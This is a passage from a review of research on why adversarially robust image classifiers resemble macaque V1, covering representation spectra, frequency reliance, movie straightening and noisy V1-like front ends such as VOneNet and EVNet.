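Kong and colleagues computed the spectrum of each network layer's responses to 2,816 photographs and fitted the exponent to components 10 through 999. In both matched pairs, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, the robust version had a higher exponent than the standard one across the layers, but all the exponents were far below 1. These results are consistent with the theory, since robust networks are less sensitive than standard ones but an attacker can still fool them.

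Across all 40 networks, however, the exponent predicted robustness poorly. Kong and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.362 between accuracy under attack and the exponent of each network's most V1-predictive layer. When they chose that layer with a different regression method, the correlation fell to 0.159 and was no longer statistically significant. But the link between robustness and V1 predictivity held with both methods, so something other than the exponent must account for most of it.

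The exponent of 1 for cortex is in doubt. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2024) showed that the cross-validated method underestimates the exponent. The method finds its components in noisy data, and the noise can rotate them away from the directions in which the signal varies most. In simulations that matched the mouse recordings, its exponents were consistently too low. Pospisil and Pillow instead estimated averages of powers of the variances, which doesn't require finding the components, and then fitted a spectrum to those averages.

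With this method, two power laws fit the mouse data better than one. The variances fall slowly at first and then about 20% more steeply than the critical rate, and the first ten components account for about 30% of the variation in the neurons' responses. The journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), keeps the conclusion that the later components decay faster than Stringer and colleagues thought. Mouse V1 would then be well within the smooth side of the limit rather than at its edge. Kong and colleagues used the older method for the macaque, so the true gap between V1 and the networks may be wider than they reported.

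### Training networks to have a chosen spectrum

If the spectrum causes robustness, imposing it on a network should make the network robust. Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, using MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They added a penalty to the training loss that grew when any variance after the tenth departed from a 1/n curve, with an extra penalty for variances above the curve. A network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units became clearly more robust to projected gradient descent under an l-infinity budget, even though it was trained without adversarial images. The researchers acknowledged that it was still far less robust than networks with the best defenses.

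In deeper networks, the results depended on which layers Nassar and colleagues penalized. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, a 1/n spectrum in the last hidden layer alone did not improve robustness, but penalizing all three layers did. In a small convolutional network, penalizing the last layer was enough. They also forced all the variances in a middle layer to be equal, which is the worst case under the theory. This made the fully connected network less robust, and a 1/n spectrum in the following layer did not restore its robustness.

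Two of their observations count against a special role for 1/n. First, penalizing the gradient of the loss with respect to the image gave more protection than imposing the spectrum, and those networks did not have 1/n spectra. Second, the single-layer network with the imposed spectrum needed many more components than the ordinary one to explain 90% of its variance. The spectral penalty seems to have spread the variance over more dimensions, whereas under the smoothness argument robustness is associated with fewer dimensions.

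Nassar and colleagues tried only an exponent of 1. *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains* (Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues, 2022) used a similar penalty with a range of target exponents. Fully connected networks trained on the digits were most robust at exponents of about 2 to 3. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories, was most accurate on clean images at exponents below 1. It was most robust at about 3, when tested with l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The same kind of network trained on digits had no clearly best exponent.

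An optimum of 2 or 3 doesn't violate the bound, which sets only a minimum. Handwritten digits have fewer dimensions than photographs, so their critical exponent could also be higher than 1. But it would reach 2 or 3 only if the digits varied along just one or two dimensions, which is hard to believe. Gerum and colleagues suggest that networks that learn a task well may end up with an exponent near 1 without that exponent causing their success. They also point out that their networks were small and learned a single task, whereas a brain has many uses for a high-dimensional code.

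Tatsukawa and Teramae question a different step in the argument, from an unsmooth code to a bad one. They calculated the Fisher information, which measures how precisely an ideal observer could recover the stimulus from the responses. For the one-dimensional code above it is

I = S / (σ₀² + σ₁² S)

where σ₀ is the strength of the noise in the neurons and σ₁ that of the noise in the stimulus. As the spectrum gets flatter, S grows without limit, but the information levels off at 1/σ₁² and never falls. The low-frequency components still work, and a good decoder can rely on them. In simulations, the decoder lost almost nothing when Tatsukawa and Teramae removed the neurons with the highest frequencies, until very few neurons were left, but it deteriorated early when they removed those with the lowest. They explain the exponent in cortex by energy: a flatter spectrum needs more neural activity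 and gains no information.

This result shows that the harm depends on how later stages read the code as well as on its spectrum. But it concerns random noise, whereas an attacker chooses the direction of the perturbation, so an unsmooth code might still fail under attack. The spectrum looks like a weak explanation of the V1 link. Adversarial training raises the exponent slightly, but the exponent hardly predicts robustness across networks, and the networks with the most cortex-like exponents are often not the most robust.

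### Preference for coarse or fine detail

The spectrum is related to spatial frequency. Stringer and colleagues found that the later components of mouse V1 responses carry finer features of the image, so a slowly falling spectrum may mean that a network devotes much of its variance to fine detail. Kong and colleagues checked this by repeating a classic physiological experiment on networks. They presented 1,000 Gabor patches, covering every combination of ten spatial frequencies (from 2.5 to 56 cycles per image), ten orientations and ten stripe positions. In the layer that best predicted V1, they recorded the frequency to which each filter responded most.

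To imitate an experiment with an animal, they drew 150 units at random and compared the distribution of preferred frequencies with a published one from 101 cells in the part of macaque V1 that serves the center of gaze. The similarity score is

score = 1 − largest gap between the two cumulative distributions

so identical distributions score 1. Over 1,000 such draws, the robust ResNet-50 averaged 0.817 and the standard one 0.763, with standard deviations of about 0.03. For ResNet-18 the scores were 0.790 and 0.771, a difference smaller than the spread between draws. Even the robust networks had many units that preferred the highest frequency tested, whereas only 4 of the 101 macaque cells fell in the corresponding range.

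Across the 40 networks, the frequency score correlated with robustness at 0.544 and with V1 predictivity at 0.663. If frequency preference were the only connection between robustness and V1 predictivity, the two should correlate at roughly 0.544 × 0.663, or 0.36. The actual correlation is 0.772, and the partial correlation controlling for the frequency score is about 0.65. By this estimate, frequency preference accounts for less than half of the link, though the score is a crude summary of how units respond to frequency, and a better measure might explain more.

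In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) proposed that networks trained to have brain-like representations become more robust partly because they inherit a preference for low frequencies. They found that putting a fixed blurring layer in front of a network also improved its robustness. This is suggestive, but a blurring layer changes both the gradients that a white-box attacker follows and the features that the network learns, so it is hard to tell which change improved robustness.

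### A direct test of the frequency explanation

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested the proposal without such a layer. They used seven ResNet-18 classifiers that had also been trained to match human brain scans, each from a different visual area. The networks matched to higher areas were more robust than those matched to V1. The researchers tested whether the gains came from low frequencies or from a middle band they call the human channel, which spans one octave (a doubling of frequency), from 28 to 56 cycles per image. Earlier experiments had found that noise in this band badly disrupts people's recognition of objects, while noise at other frequencies has little effect.

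To find out which frequencies a network relies on, Shao and colleagues used the attacks themselves. An attack with a limited budget should put most of its power where the network is most sensitive. They computed perturbations by projected gradient descent with an l-infinity budget of 4/255 and kept only those that turned a correct answer into a wrong one, about 1,900 per network. They then took the Fourier transform of each perturbation, combined the power at each frequency across all orientations, and divided by the total. The result is the share of the attack's power at each spatial frequency. For the seven networks and three controls, they correlated the change in each band's share, relative to an ordinary network, with the gain in robustness:

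| Band, in cycles per image | Rank correlation with the gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The frequency profiles were similar with other budgets and attack methods. The correlation of 0.98 is strong but not conclusive, because it is based on the ranks of only ten networks. The four correlations are also not independent. The shares must add up to 100%, so a network that becomes less sensitive to the finest detail will have a larger share somewhere else.

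Shao and colleagues then used phase scrambling to train new networks, without any brain data, to rely on particular bands. A Fourier transform breaks an image into waves, each with an amplitude, which sets its contrast, and a phase, which sets its position. Randomizing the phases in a band destroys its edges and shapes but leaves its contrast unchanged. The researchers replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with versions that kept the original phases only in the chosen band. They trained five networks for each condition and attacked them with l-infinity budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

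Networks biased toward the human channel became less robust than ordinary ones, and the stronger bias reduced robustness more. Three ways of favoring low frequencies left robustness unchanged or improved it modestly. Combining the human channel with the frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image again made networks less robust than ordinary ones. The attacks on each network shifted toward the band it had learned to rely on, which shows that the training had worked as intended.

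They also ran the reverse experiment, scrambling one band and leaving the rest of the image intact. Scrambling the human channel reduced robustness, but scrambling the lowest frequencies reduced it more. So the human channel, the band with the 0.98 correlation, was neither sufficient for robustness nor especially necessary. Low frequencies explained robustness better, but they didn't account for the size of the gains. The networks biased toward low frequencies had shifted their reliance toward them much further than the networks that imitated the brain, but gained less robustness. If low frequencies were the main mechanism, the larger shift should have produced at least as large a gain.

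The experiment has a few weaknesses. According to the paper's methods, the preserved middle band was centered at 4.5 octaves, or about 23 cycles per image, below the 28-to-56 band in which the researchers measured the correlation. The attacks did shift toward the intended range, so the mismatch probably doesn't explain the harm, but repeating the experiment with matching bands would make that more certain. Shao and colleagues also changed only the training images. Neurons within a cortical area prefer different frequencies, and a network built with similar variety might behave differently.

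A larger limitation is that Shao and colleagues asked why imitating the brain makes a network robust, not why robust networks predict V1 recordings. They did compare the new networks with brain scans of V1 and found little or no gain in similarity, apart from a modest one for the strongest version of one low-frequency bias. But they used the networks' last layer before the output, and the layers that best predict V1 are much earlier. A preference for coarser detail in the early layers could still be part of the reason robust networks predict V1 well, though it explains at most a small part of robustness itself.

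### Straighter paths for natural movies

Robust networks also resemble the visual system in a way that neither explanation directly predicts. As a movie plays, the pixel values of successive frames trace a path through the space of all images, and this path is usually very curved. Earlier experiments by Hénaff and colleagues had found that the path is about 30 degrees straighter in human perception than in pixels, and about 10 degrees straighter in macaque V1. Straight paths make the next frame easier to predict, because an observer can extend the line.

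Toosi and Issa (2023), in *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks*, measured the same thing in versions of ResNet-50. With r(t) for a layer's response to frame t,

curvature at t = angle between r(t) − r(t−1) and r(t+1) − r(t)

They averaged this angle over each movie and subtracted the same average for the raw pixels. Averaged over the 11 movies, the standard network made the paths about 4 degrees more curved, while a robust one with an l2 training budget of 3 made them about 16 degrees straighter. The robust network had the straighter path for every movie, but the results varied widely between movies. Both networks straightened the path for a clip of leaves by more than 50 degrees and made the path for a clip of water more curved. None of these networks had been trained on movies or trained to predict anything over time.

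Networks trained on images with random noise also straightened the movies, and they predicted V1 better than standard networks did, so adversarial training was not necessary. Among the noise-trained networks, the best predictor of V1 had an intermediate noise level and classified only 23.75% of clean ImageNet images correctly. Toosi and Issa found that the layers that fit V1 best straightened the movies by about as much as V1 does.

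Toosi and Issa also report that straightening tracked the fit to V1 more closely than robustness did. The comparison somewhat favors straightening, because a network has a different curvature in every layer but only one robustness score, which can't track differences between layers. It is also unclear why training against noise straightens a network's responses to movies. A smooth code limits how far the response moves from one frame to the next, but the response could still change direction sharply at every step. Toosi and Issa checked whether the robust networks mainly straightened movies whose frames lie close together in pixel space, as might be expected if training had simply made responses uniform within a small region. They found a weak tendency to do so in the noise-trained networks, and either no tendency or the opposite one in the adversarially trained networks.

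A network can also be more robust without straightening movies in its learned layers. Toosi and Issa tested a ResNet-50 with the fixed V1 filters of Dapello and colleagues as its first stage. That network is more robust than an ordinary one. Its fixed filters straightened movies, but the effect disappeared in the layers that had learned from data.

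## Networks with a simulated V1 at the front

Dapello and colleagues tested whether resembling V1 makes a network robust, which a correlation across existing networks cannot establish. They replaced the first layers of ordinary classifiers with a fixed simulation of V1, trained the remaining layers on ImageNet in the usual way, and attacked the resulting networks, which they named VOneNets. VOneNets withstood very small perturbations far better than ordinary networks. But most of the gain depends on random noise in the simulated neurons, and it almost disappears at the perturbation sizes researchers normally use to test defenses.

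### How the front end works

Dapello and colleagues built VOneNets from AlexNet, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a shallow network with recurrent connections. The results below are for the ResNet-50 version unless stated otherwise. An image passes through three fixed stages before it reaches any trainable layer.

The first stage is a bank of 512 Gabor filters. With u for position across the stripes of a filter and v for position along them, each filter has the form

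G(u, v) ∝ exp[ −½ (u²/σᵤ² + v²/σᵥ²) ] · cos(2πfu + φ)

The cosine is a grating with spatial frequency f and phase φ, and the exponential makes it fade toward the borders. A fifth parameter, the orientation θ, sets the directions of u and v in the image. The researchers sampled the orientations, frequencies and sizes from published distributions for macaque V1 neurons near the center of gaze, and the phases from a uniform distribution. They did not fit the filters to the recordings they later used to score the model.

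To convert degrees of visual angle into pixels, they assumed that the 224-pixel image spans 8 degrees, which gives 28 pixels per degree. They capped the frequency at 5.6 cycles per degree, so the finest stripes repeat every five pixels. Each filter covers a window of 25 by 25 pixels and takes input from only one of the three color channels. The first-layer filters in an ordinary ResNet-50 are only 7 pixels wide and vary much less in size and frequency.

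In the second stage, half of the channels imitate simple cells and half imitate complex cells. If S is the output of a filter, the simple cell's response is

simple = max(0, S)

A complex cell combines two filters that are identical except that their stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

complex = √[ (S₁² + S₂²) / 2 ]

As a grating that matches the filters slides sideways across the image, S₁ varies as A cos ψ and S₂ as A sin ψ. Their squares add up to A², so the complex cell's response stays at A/√2, while the simple cell's response rises and falls with the grating's position, as it does in the animal.

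The third stage adds noise. When an experimenter shows a monkey the same image repeatedly, the variance of a V1 neuron's spike count is roughly equal to its mean. For a unit with response R, the simulation therefore computes

noisy response = R + √R · z

where z is a fresh random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The amount of noise depends on the scale of R, so the researchers first rescaled the responses to match real V1 neurons, which fire an average of 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds when an image is present. At that level the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324, or 0.57, which is nearly twice the response itself. Any single unit is thus very unreliable, and the later layers have to pool many of them. The noise stays on both in training and in testing.

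A trainable layer then compresses the 512 channels to the number that the rest of ResNet-50 takes as input, and the remaining layers work as an ordinary classifier.

### Accuracy on clean, corrupted and attacked images

Dapello and colleagues compared the hybrid with an ordinary ResNet-50 and two other ResNet-50s. The first was adversarially trained with an l-infinity budget of 4/255. The second was trained on adversarial noise and stylized images, and had the best published accuracy on corrupted images at the time.

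They tested two kinds of disturbance, corruptions and adversarial attacks. The corruptions, which aren't designed to fool a particular network, come from ImageNet-C, a standard collection of 15 types of damage, such as fog, blur and compression artifacts, each at five levels of severity. The attacks used 64 steps of projected gradient descent, at two budgets in each of three norms: 1/1020 and 1/255 in l-infinity, 0.15 and 0.6 in l2, and 40 and 160 in l1.

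| ResNet-50 version | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) | Attacked, mean of six (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6 | 38.8 | 16.4 |
| Simulated V1 in front | 71.7 | 40.0 | 51.1 |
| Adversarial training | 62.4 | 32.3 | 52.3 |
| Adversarial noise and stylized images | 74.1 | 52.6 | 17.3 |

The simulated V1 raised accuracy under attack by almost 35 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by about 4. On corrupted images the average gain was only 1.2 points, but the effect varied widely by corruption. Accuracy rose from 47.0% to 63.3% on pixelated images, but fell from 43.6% to 30.1% in fog and from 38.8% to 28.5% on low-contrast images. The hybrid does beat the other defenses on an average of attacks and corruptions, which is the paper's headline result, but that average combines the large gain under attack with the very small gain on corrupted images.

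The near tie with adversarial training also depends on the choice of budgets. All six are small, and many of the perturbations are too faint for an ordinary monitor to display. The adversarially trained network was trained on l-infinity changes of 4/255, four times the larger l-infinity budget in this test, which lowered its clean accuracy by 13 points to 62.4%. Its accuracy under attack can't exceed that figure, so it can't match the hybrid at the smallest l1 and l2 budgets, where the hybrid scored 64.2% and 65.3%.

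In *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) retrained the ordinary network and a slightly modified VOneNet, and also tested them at larger budgets. The paper gives two conflicting sets of values for its larger l2 budgets, so the table omits them.

| Attack budget | Ordinary ResNet-50 (%) | VOneNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
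| l-infinity, 1/1020 | 23.4 | 62.6 |
| l-infinity, 1/255 | 0.4 | 30.4 |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| l-infinity, 16/255 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| l2, 0.15 | 37.2 | 66.2 |
| l2, 0.6 | 1.8 | 42.3 |
| l1, 40 | 33.6 | 64.5 |
| l1, 160 | 1.7 | 37.3 |
| l1, 640 | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| l1, 2560 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

With the front end, the network still seems to fail, but at larger perturbations. Dapello and colleagues estimate that the hybrid tolerates perturbations about four times as large as the ordinary network does at the same accuracy. When Piper and colleagues averaged over all twelve of their attacks, adversarial training did better than VOneNet, with 31.3% against 26.1%.

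At 4/255, the usual l-infinity budget for ImageNet, VOneNet kept 1.2% accuracy. The robust ResNet-101 and Swin-L that Reznik and colleagues tested kept 42.2% and 62.3% at the same budget under AutoAttack. A simulated V1 is therefore far from competitive as a defense, but it is still scientifically interesting because the network was trained without adversarial perturbations.

### Removing the parts one at a time

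Because each part of the front end corresponds to something in V1, Dapello and colleagues could remove or alter the parts separately and retrain the network each time. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the complete VOneNet, in percentage points.

| Change to the front end | Attacked | Corrupted | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter parameters drawn uniformly | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
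| No filters above 2 cycles per degree | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No filters below 2 cycles per degree | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Noise contributes far more than anything else to the hybrid's accuracy under adversarial attack. Without it, that accuracy falls to about 20.5%, only 4 points above the ordinary ResNet-50's. On corrupted images, the noise slightly lowers accuracy. Robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions therefore have largely separate causes, and a result for one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

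When the researchers added the same noise to the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, scaled to the same spike counts, the network achieved less than half of the full hybrid's gain on the combined measure of attacks and corruptions. The V1 filters did little without the noise but more than doubled its benefit. Noise in the pixels doesn't seem to be a substitute either, since the network trained on adversarial noise reached only 17.3% under attack.

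Removing the high-frequency filters, those above 2 cycles per degree, lowered accuracy under attack by 3.8 points and clean accuracy by even more, so accuracy under attack stayed at about 71% of clean accuracy. If robust networks owe their robustness to ignoring fine detail, removing these filters should have helped. Removing the complex cells reduced the ratio to 64%, which makes them the most useful of the noise-free components under attack. One possible reason is that an attacker can't change a complex cell's response just by shifting a faint stripe pattern sideways.

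The simulated V1 has eight times as many channels as the layer it replaces, but this doesn't explain the gain in robustness. When Dapello and colleagues varied the number of channels from 64 to 1,024, the versions with 64 and 128 were the most robust to attack, even though wider networks are often more robust.

These ablations also complicate the link between robustness and agreement with V1. The front end predicts V1 recordings about equally well with and without noise, as expected, because neural predictivity compares average responses and the noise averages out. The component responsible for most of the robustness therefore doesn't improve the score that correlates with robustness across networks. If that correlation has a common cause, it must be something other than the noise, because ordinary and adversarially trained networks have no noise.

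### Whether the noise only hides the gradient

A defense can look strong simply because it breaks the attack used to test it. Projected gradient descent uses gradients to determine which way to change each pixel. If the network makes those gradients useless, the attack fails even though damaging perturbations still exist, and an attacker with a better method will find them. Researchers call this gradient masking. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues showed that many published defenses, including some based on random noise, mostly failed once the attacker corrected for it.

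Noise can mask gradients if it makes the model's responses whole numbers, as real spike counts are. A tiny change to the image then either leaves a response unchanged or makes it jump, so the attacker has no useful slope to follow. Dapello and colleagues avoided this problem by using the continuous noise described above. Once the random number z is fixed, R + √R · z varies smoothly with the image, and the attacker can compute an exact gradient.

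The other problem is that this gradient is exact only for one draw of z, and the next draw will be different. An attacker who follows the gradient for one draw may take a step that does nothing for the others. What the attacker really wants to raise is the average loss over all draws. The remedy is to run the network k times on the same perturbed image, with independent noise z₁, …, zₖ, and to average the gradients:

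step direction = (1/k) · [ ∇ₓ L(x + δ, z₁) + … + ∇ₓ L(x + δ, zₖ) ]

The random error in this average shrinks as 1/√k, so it is about a third as large with ten draws as with one, and about an eleventh as large with 128. Dapello and colleagues used ten draws at every step. At an l-infinity budget of 1/255, this lowered the hybrid's accuracy from 36.4% to 30.3%, so using a single draw had overstated its robustness.

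The paper's published peer reviews show how seriously the reviewers took this problem. One reviewer of Dapello and colleagues pointed out that almost all earlier claims of this kind had failed, that the study relied on one attack with small steps, and that ten draws might be too few given how noisy the simulated neurons are. The researchers then searched for stronger attacks on 500 images at a budget of 1/255:

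- Larger steps with 128 draws reduced accuracy from 29.2% to 26.0%, compared with 0.8% for the ordinary network.
- Increasing the number of steps to 1,000 took off another half a point.
- Starting from five to ten different random points made no difference.

The same reviewer supported acceptance after seeing these controls but remained "somewhat skeptical", partly because nobody had explained why the front end should work.

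In the most convincing control, Dapello and colleagues took the network trained with noise, switched the noise off, and attacked it. Without noise, the network gives the same answer every time, so random gradients can't be protecting it, yet it kept more than half of the gain in accuracy under attack. They also tried a different algorithm on this noise-free version, the Brendel and Bethge attack. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers toward the original image. Accuracies were nearly the same as under projected gradient descent. Training with noise must therefore have changed what the later layers learned, and noise at test time adds a further, smaller effect.

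These checks make gradient masking an unlikely explanation for most of the gain at small budgets. They used only variants of one attack on the noisy version, so they are less thorough than the tests researchers now expect of a defense.

### Why noise helps against small perturbations

The following year, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), a group that included several of the same researchers, looked for the missing explanation in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*. They studied the cloud of responses that a single image produces inside a network. In an ordinary network, a clean image produces a single point. If an attacker perturbs the image in many ways within a budget, the responses form a cloud around that point. In a VOneNet, even the clean image produces a cloud, because the noise changes every time.

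The researchers perturbed 100 images 50 times each, using a single-step attack at l-infinity budgets up to 8/255. The perturbed versions of each image form a cloud, which the researchers followed from layer to layer in each type of network. They measured a cloud's width as its radius times the square root of its number of dimensions. This width determines how easily a linear classifier can separate one cloud from others.

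Adversarial training taught the network to map small changes in the image to small changes in the response, so the clouds stayed about the same width throughout the network. In the VOneNet the clouds became wider, much as in an ordinary network. At small perturbation budgets, though, they were no harder to separate from one another than the clouds that noise alone produced from clean images, so the noise partly masked the perturbation.

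To check this, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell responses to the clean image from responses to perturbed versions of it. The classifier did poorly at small budgets because the two sets of responses overlapped, but the overlap shrank as the budget grew. A one-dimensional example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that clean and perturbed responses each have a standard deviation of 1. If their averages are 0.5 apart, the best possible classifier is wrong 40% of the time, not much better than guessing. If a perturbation eight times as large moves the averages 4 apart, it is wrong only 2% of the time. The shrinking overlap fits the accuracies in the table above, where VOneNet does well at 1/1020 and fails at 4/255.

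Noise should also reduce accuracy on clean images, because noise that blurs the difference between a clean dog and a perturbed dog also blurs the difference between dogs and trucks. Dapello, Feather and colleagues increased the noise step by step in small networks trained on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell steadily, while accuracy under attack rose at first and then fell. The noise level in real neurons is not necessarily the best one for a network. In the original study, changing the assumed counting window from 25 to 200 milliseconds, which halves the noise relative to the average response, had little effect on performance.

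The details of V1's noise don't seem to be essential either. A VOneNet with Gaussian noise of the same size in every unit performed about as well on ImageNet as the original, in which the noise variance follows the mean response. The researchers also added noise to a network that recognizes spoken words, just after a stage that simulates the ear. They had no neural recordings to set the noise level, so they tried several. At the best level, the network was only slightly less accurate under attack than an adversarially trained one. Here too, part of the benefit remained when they switched the noise off for testing, and the response clouds then resembled those of the adversarially trained network.

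These results explain the effect of noise at test time well, but they explain less about why noise is so much more effective behind V1-like filters than behind the learned filters of a ResNet-50. The researchers leave that question for future work. The overlap test is also limited to what a linear classifier can detect, but the layers after the front end are nonlinear.

### An independent test with a larger budget

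Su and Kempe (2023) independently tested the front end in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*. They used a small three-layer network, the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, and an l-infinity budget of 8/255, which is standard for that dataset and eight times the larger l-infinity budget in the original study. They also tried replacing the simulated V1 with a scattering transform, a fixed sequence of wavelet filters derived mathematically, without measurements from animals. Like Dapello and colleagues, they averaged ten gradients per attack step.

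| First stage | Clean (%) | Projected gradient descent (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated V1 with its usual noise | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| Simulated V1 without noise | 64.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Random fixed filters with the same noise | 68.3 | 0.1 | 11.3 |
| Scattering transform with Gaussian noise | 46.1 | 24.8 | 39.9 |
| Scattering transform without noise | 76.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Learned filters, adversarial training | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

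The network with a simulated V1 kept 9.5% accuracy under attack, about the same as random guessing among ten categories, though an undefended network falls to zero. Adversarial training kept more than three times as much at the same clean accuracy. Both the filters and the noise were necessary, as in the original ablations.

AutoAttack (last column) is supposed to be a harder test than projected gradient descent, and it did lower the accuracy of the adversarially trained network. But every network with noise scored higher under AutoAttack, even though Su and Kempe used the version meant for random defenses. Any attack gives only an upper limit on a network's robust accuracy, so the lower of the two figures is the better estimate. Someone who looked only at AutoAttack would wrongly conclude that the simulated V1 matches adversarial training, because noise can make an attack fail without making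 the network robust.

The scattering transform did much better than the simulated V1, which suggests that such a front end doesn't need the macaque measurements to work. V1-like filtering may still be useful, since the wavelets are small oriented waves at several scales, much like Gabor filters. The comparison may also be unfair to the simulated V1, because Su and Kempe used its default filters, which its designers had chosen for 224-pixel images.

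Su and Kempe also conclude that the simulated V1 needs noise whose variance increases with the mean, since its accuracy under attack fell to almost zero with uniform Gaussian noise. This appears to contradict the ImageNet result of Dapello, Feather and colleagues, probably because the uniform noise was too weak. Su and Kempe's formula gives the V1-like noise a standard deviation of at least √0.07/0.35, or about 0.76, even in a silent unit, and more in an active one. The strongest uniform noise they tried with these filters had a standard deviation of 0.35, so their experiment changed the amount of noise as well as its form.

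### Whether the filters must match V1

In the original ablation, drawing the filter parameters uniformly changed accuracy under attack by 0.4 points, less than the variation between training runs. This first hinted that V1's exact mix of filters matters little under attack. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023), which shares one author with the original study, reached a different conclusion for corruptions. It compared two versions of the filter bank in ResNet-18 networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images. One version drew its parameters from the macaque distributions, and the other drew each parameter uniformly and independently from the same range. Neither version included the noise.

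The biological version was 7.85% more accurate, in relative terms, than an ordinary ResNet-18 on corrupted images. The uniform version was 8.72% less accurate than the biological one, which put it slightly below the ordinary network. The biological version did better on all 15 types of corruption and marginally better on clean images.

To find out why, Barbulescu and colleagues grouped the filters by cell type, frequency and size. They estimated each group's influence on the rest of the network by multiplying the number of filters by their average response and by the average size of the weights applied to their outputs. For groups in both versions, the trained networks had learned similar weights (a correlation of 0.75), but the groups with the most influence were different (0.18, not statistically significant). In the uniform version, very small filters tuned to very high frequencies had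 the most influence. V1 has few neurons of this kind, and the biological version relied mostly on larger filters tuned to somewhat lower frequencies.

The word "necessary" in the title is too strong for robustness in general. This experiment included no attacks, and the uniform filters performed as well as the biological ones in the earlier study that did include them. The experiment also compared the macaque distribution with only one alternative, which has many filters that respond strongly to pixel noise. Other distributions that avoid such filters might work as well as V1's.

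The original ablations had shown that different front ends handle different corruptions well. For example, dropping the high-frequency filters raised accuracy by about 7 points on images with pixel noise but lowered it by 9.5 points on images with fog. Baidya, Dapello, DiCarlo and Marques built on this in 2021 by combining variants of the V1 model to improve robustness to corruptions.

### Adding the retina and thalamus

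The retina and thalamus change the signal considerably before it reaches V1. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) put a fixed model of these stages before the Gabor filters and called the full combination EVNet, for early vision network. Like Barbulescu and colleagues, they left out noise and tested only corruptions on Tiny ImageNet. The table gives the relative gain in accuracy on corrupted images over the ordinary network.

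| Fixed stages | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 only | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Retina and thalamus only | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 18.1% | 20.7% |

The benefits of the two stages add up to some extent, but the earlier one contributes more, especially in VGG-16.

The 2025 version brought the noise back, moved to full-size ImageNet images and ResNet-50, and added attacks. It models two kinds of cells in parallel. Parvocellular cells have small receptive fields and compare colors, such as red with green. Magnocellular cells have larger receptive fields, ignore color and respond strongly to contrast. Piper and colleagues process the image in four steps:

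1. Light adaptation subtracts the image's mean brightness from every pixel and divides by the same mean, so that doubling the illumination changes nothing.
2. A center-surround filter compares each point with its neighborhood. Its weight at distance r from the center is exp(−r²/r_c²) − k · exp(−r²/r_s²), a narrow positive peak minus a broad, shallow one.
3. Contrast normalization divides each response by (c + local contrast)ⁿ, which weakens responses in high-contrast regions.
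4. Random noise imitates the variability of neurons at this stage. The V1 stage then adds only enough further noise to bring the total variance up to the mean.

The researchers chose the constants by showing gratings to the simulated cells and searching for values that reproduced six published measurements from the thalamus, such as the size of the center and the strength of suppression by the surround.

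EVNet improved on VOneNet mainly at intermediate budgets. At an l-infinity budget of 1/255, its accuracy was 38.8%, compared with 30.4% for VOneNet. The two were tied at 1/1020, and EVNet's accuracy was only 3.0% at 4/255. Clean accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.4%. The researchers checked for gradient masking by raising the number of noise draws from 10 to 64, which lowered accuracy only slightly. The approach also worked with other networks, but with a larger loss of clean accuracy. With EfficientNet-B0, average accuracy over the six weaker attacks rose from 20.9% to 45.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 68.1% to 61.4%.

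On corrupted images, EVNet reached 41.9% accuracy, against 40.4% for VOneNet and about 39% for the ordinary network. PRIME, a method that trains a network on many random distortions of each image, helped far more, bringing an ordinary ResNet-50 to 52.6%. Adding either front end to PRIME raised this by less than a point but about doubled average accuracy under attack, from 14.3% to 28.7% with the V1 stage alone and to 30.7% with all the stages. Adversarial training reached a similar 31.3% under attack, but its accuracy on clean images was only 62.4%, against 72.0% for PRIME with all the stages.

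Piper and colleagues then removed parts of EVNet, using the six weaker attacks:

| Version | Attacked (%) | Corrupted (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOneNet | 50.5 | 40.4 | 72.9 |
| Complete EVNet | 53.8 | 41.9 | 70.5 |
| Without parvocellular cells | 46.7 | 34.9 | 60.7 |
| Without magnocellular cells | 54.0 | 42.2 | 70.3 |
| Without light adaptation | 55.1 | 40.4 | 69.8 |
| Without contrast normalization | 53.5 | 41.7 | 70.7 |
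| Without noise before V1 | 48.5 | 41.9 | 72.6 |
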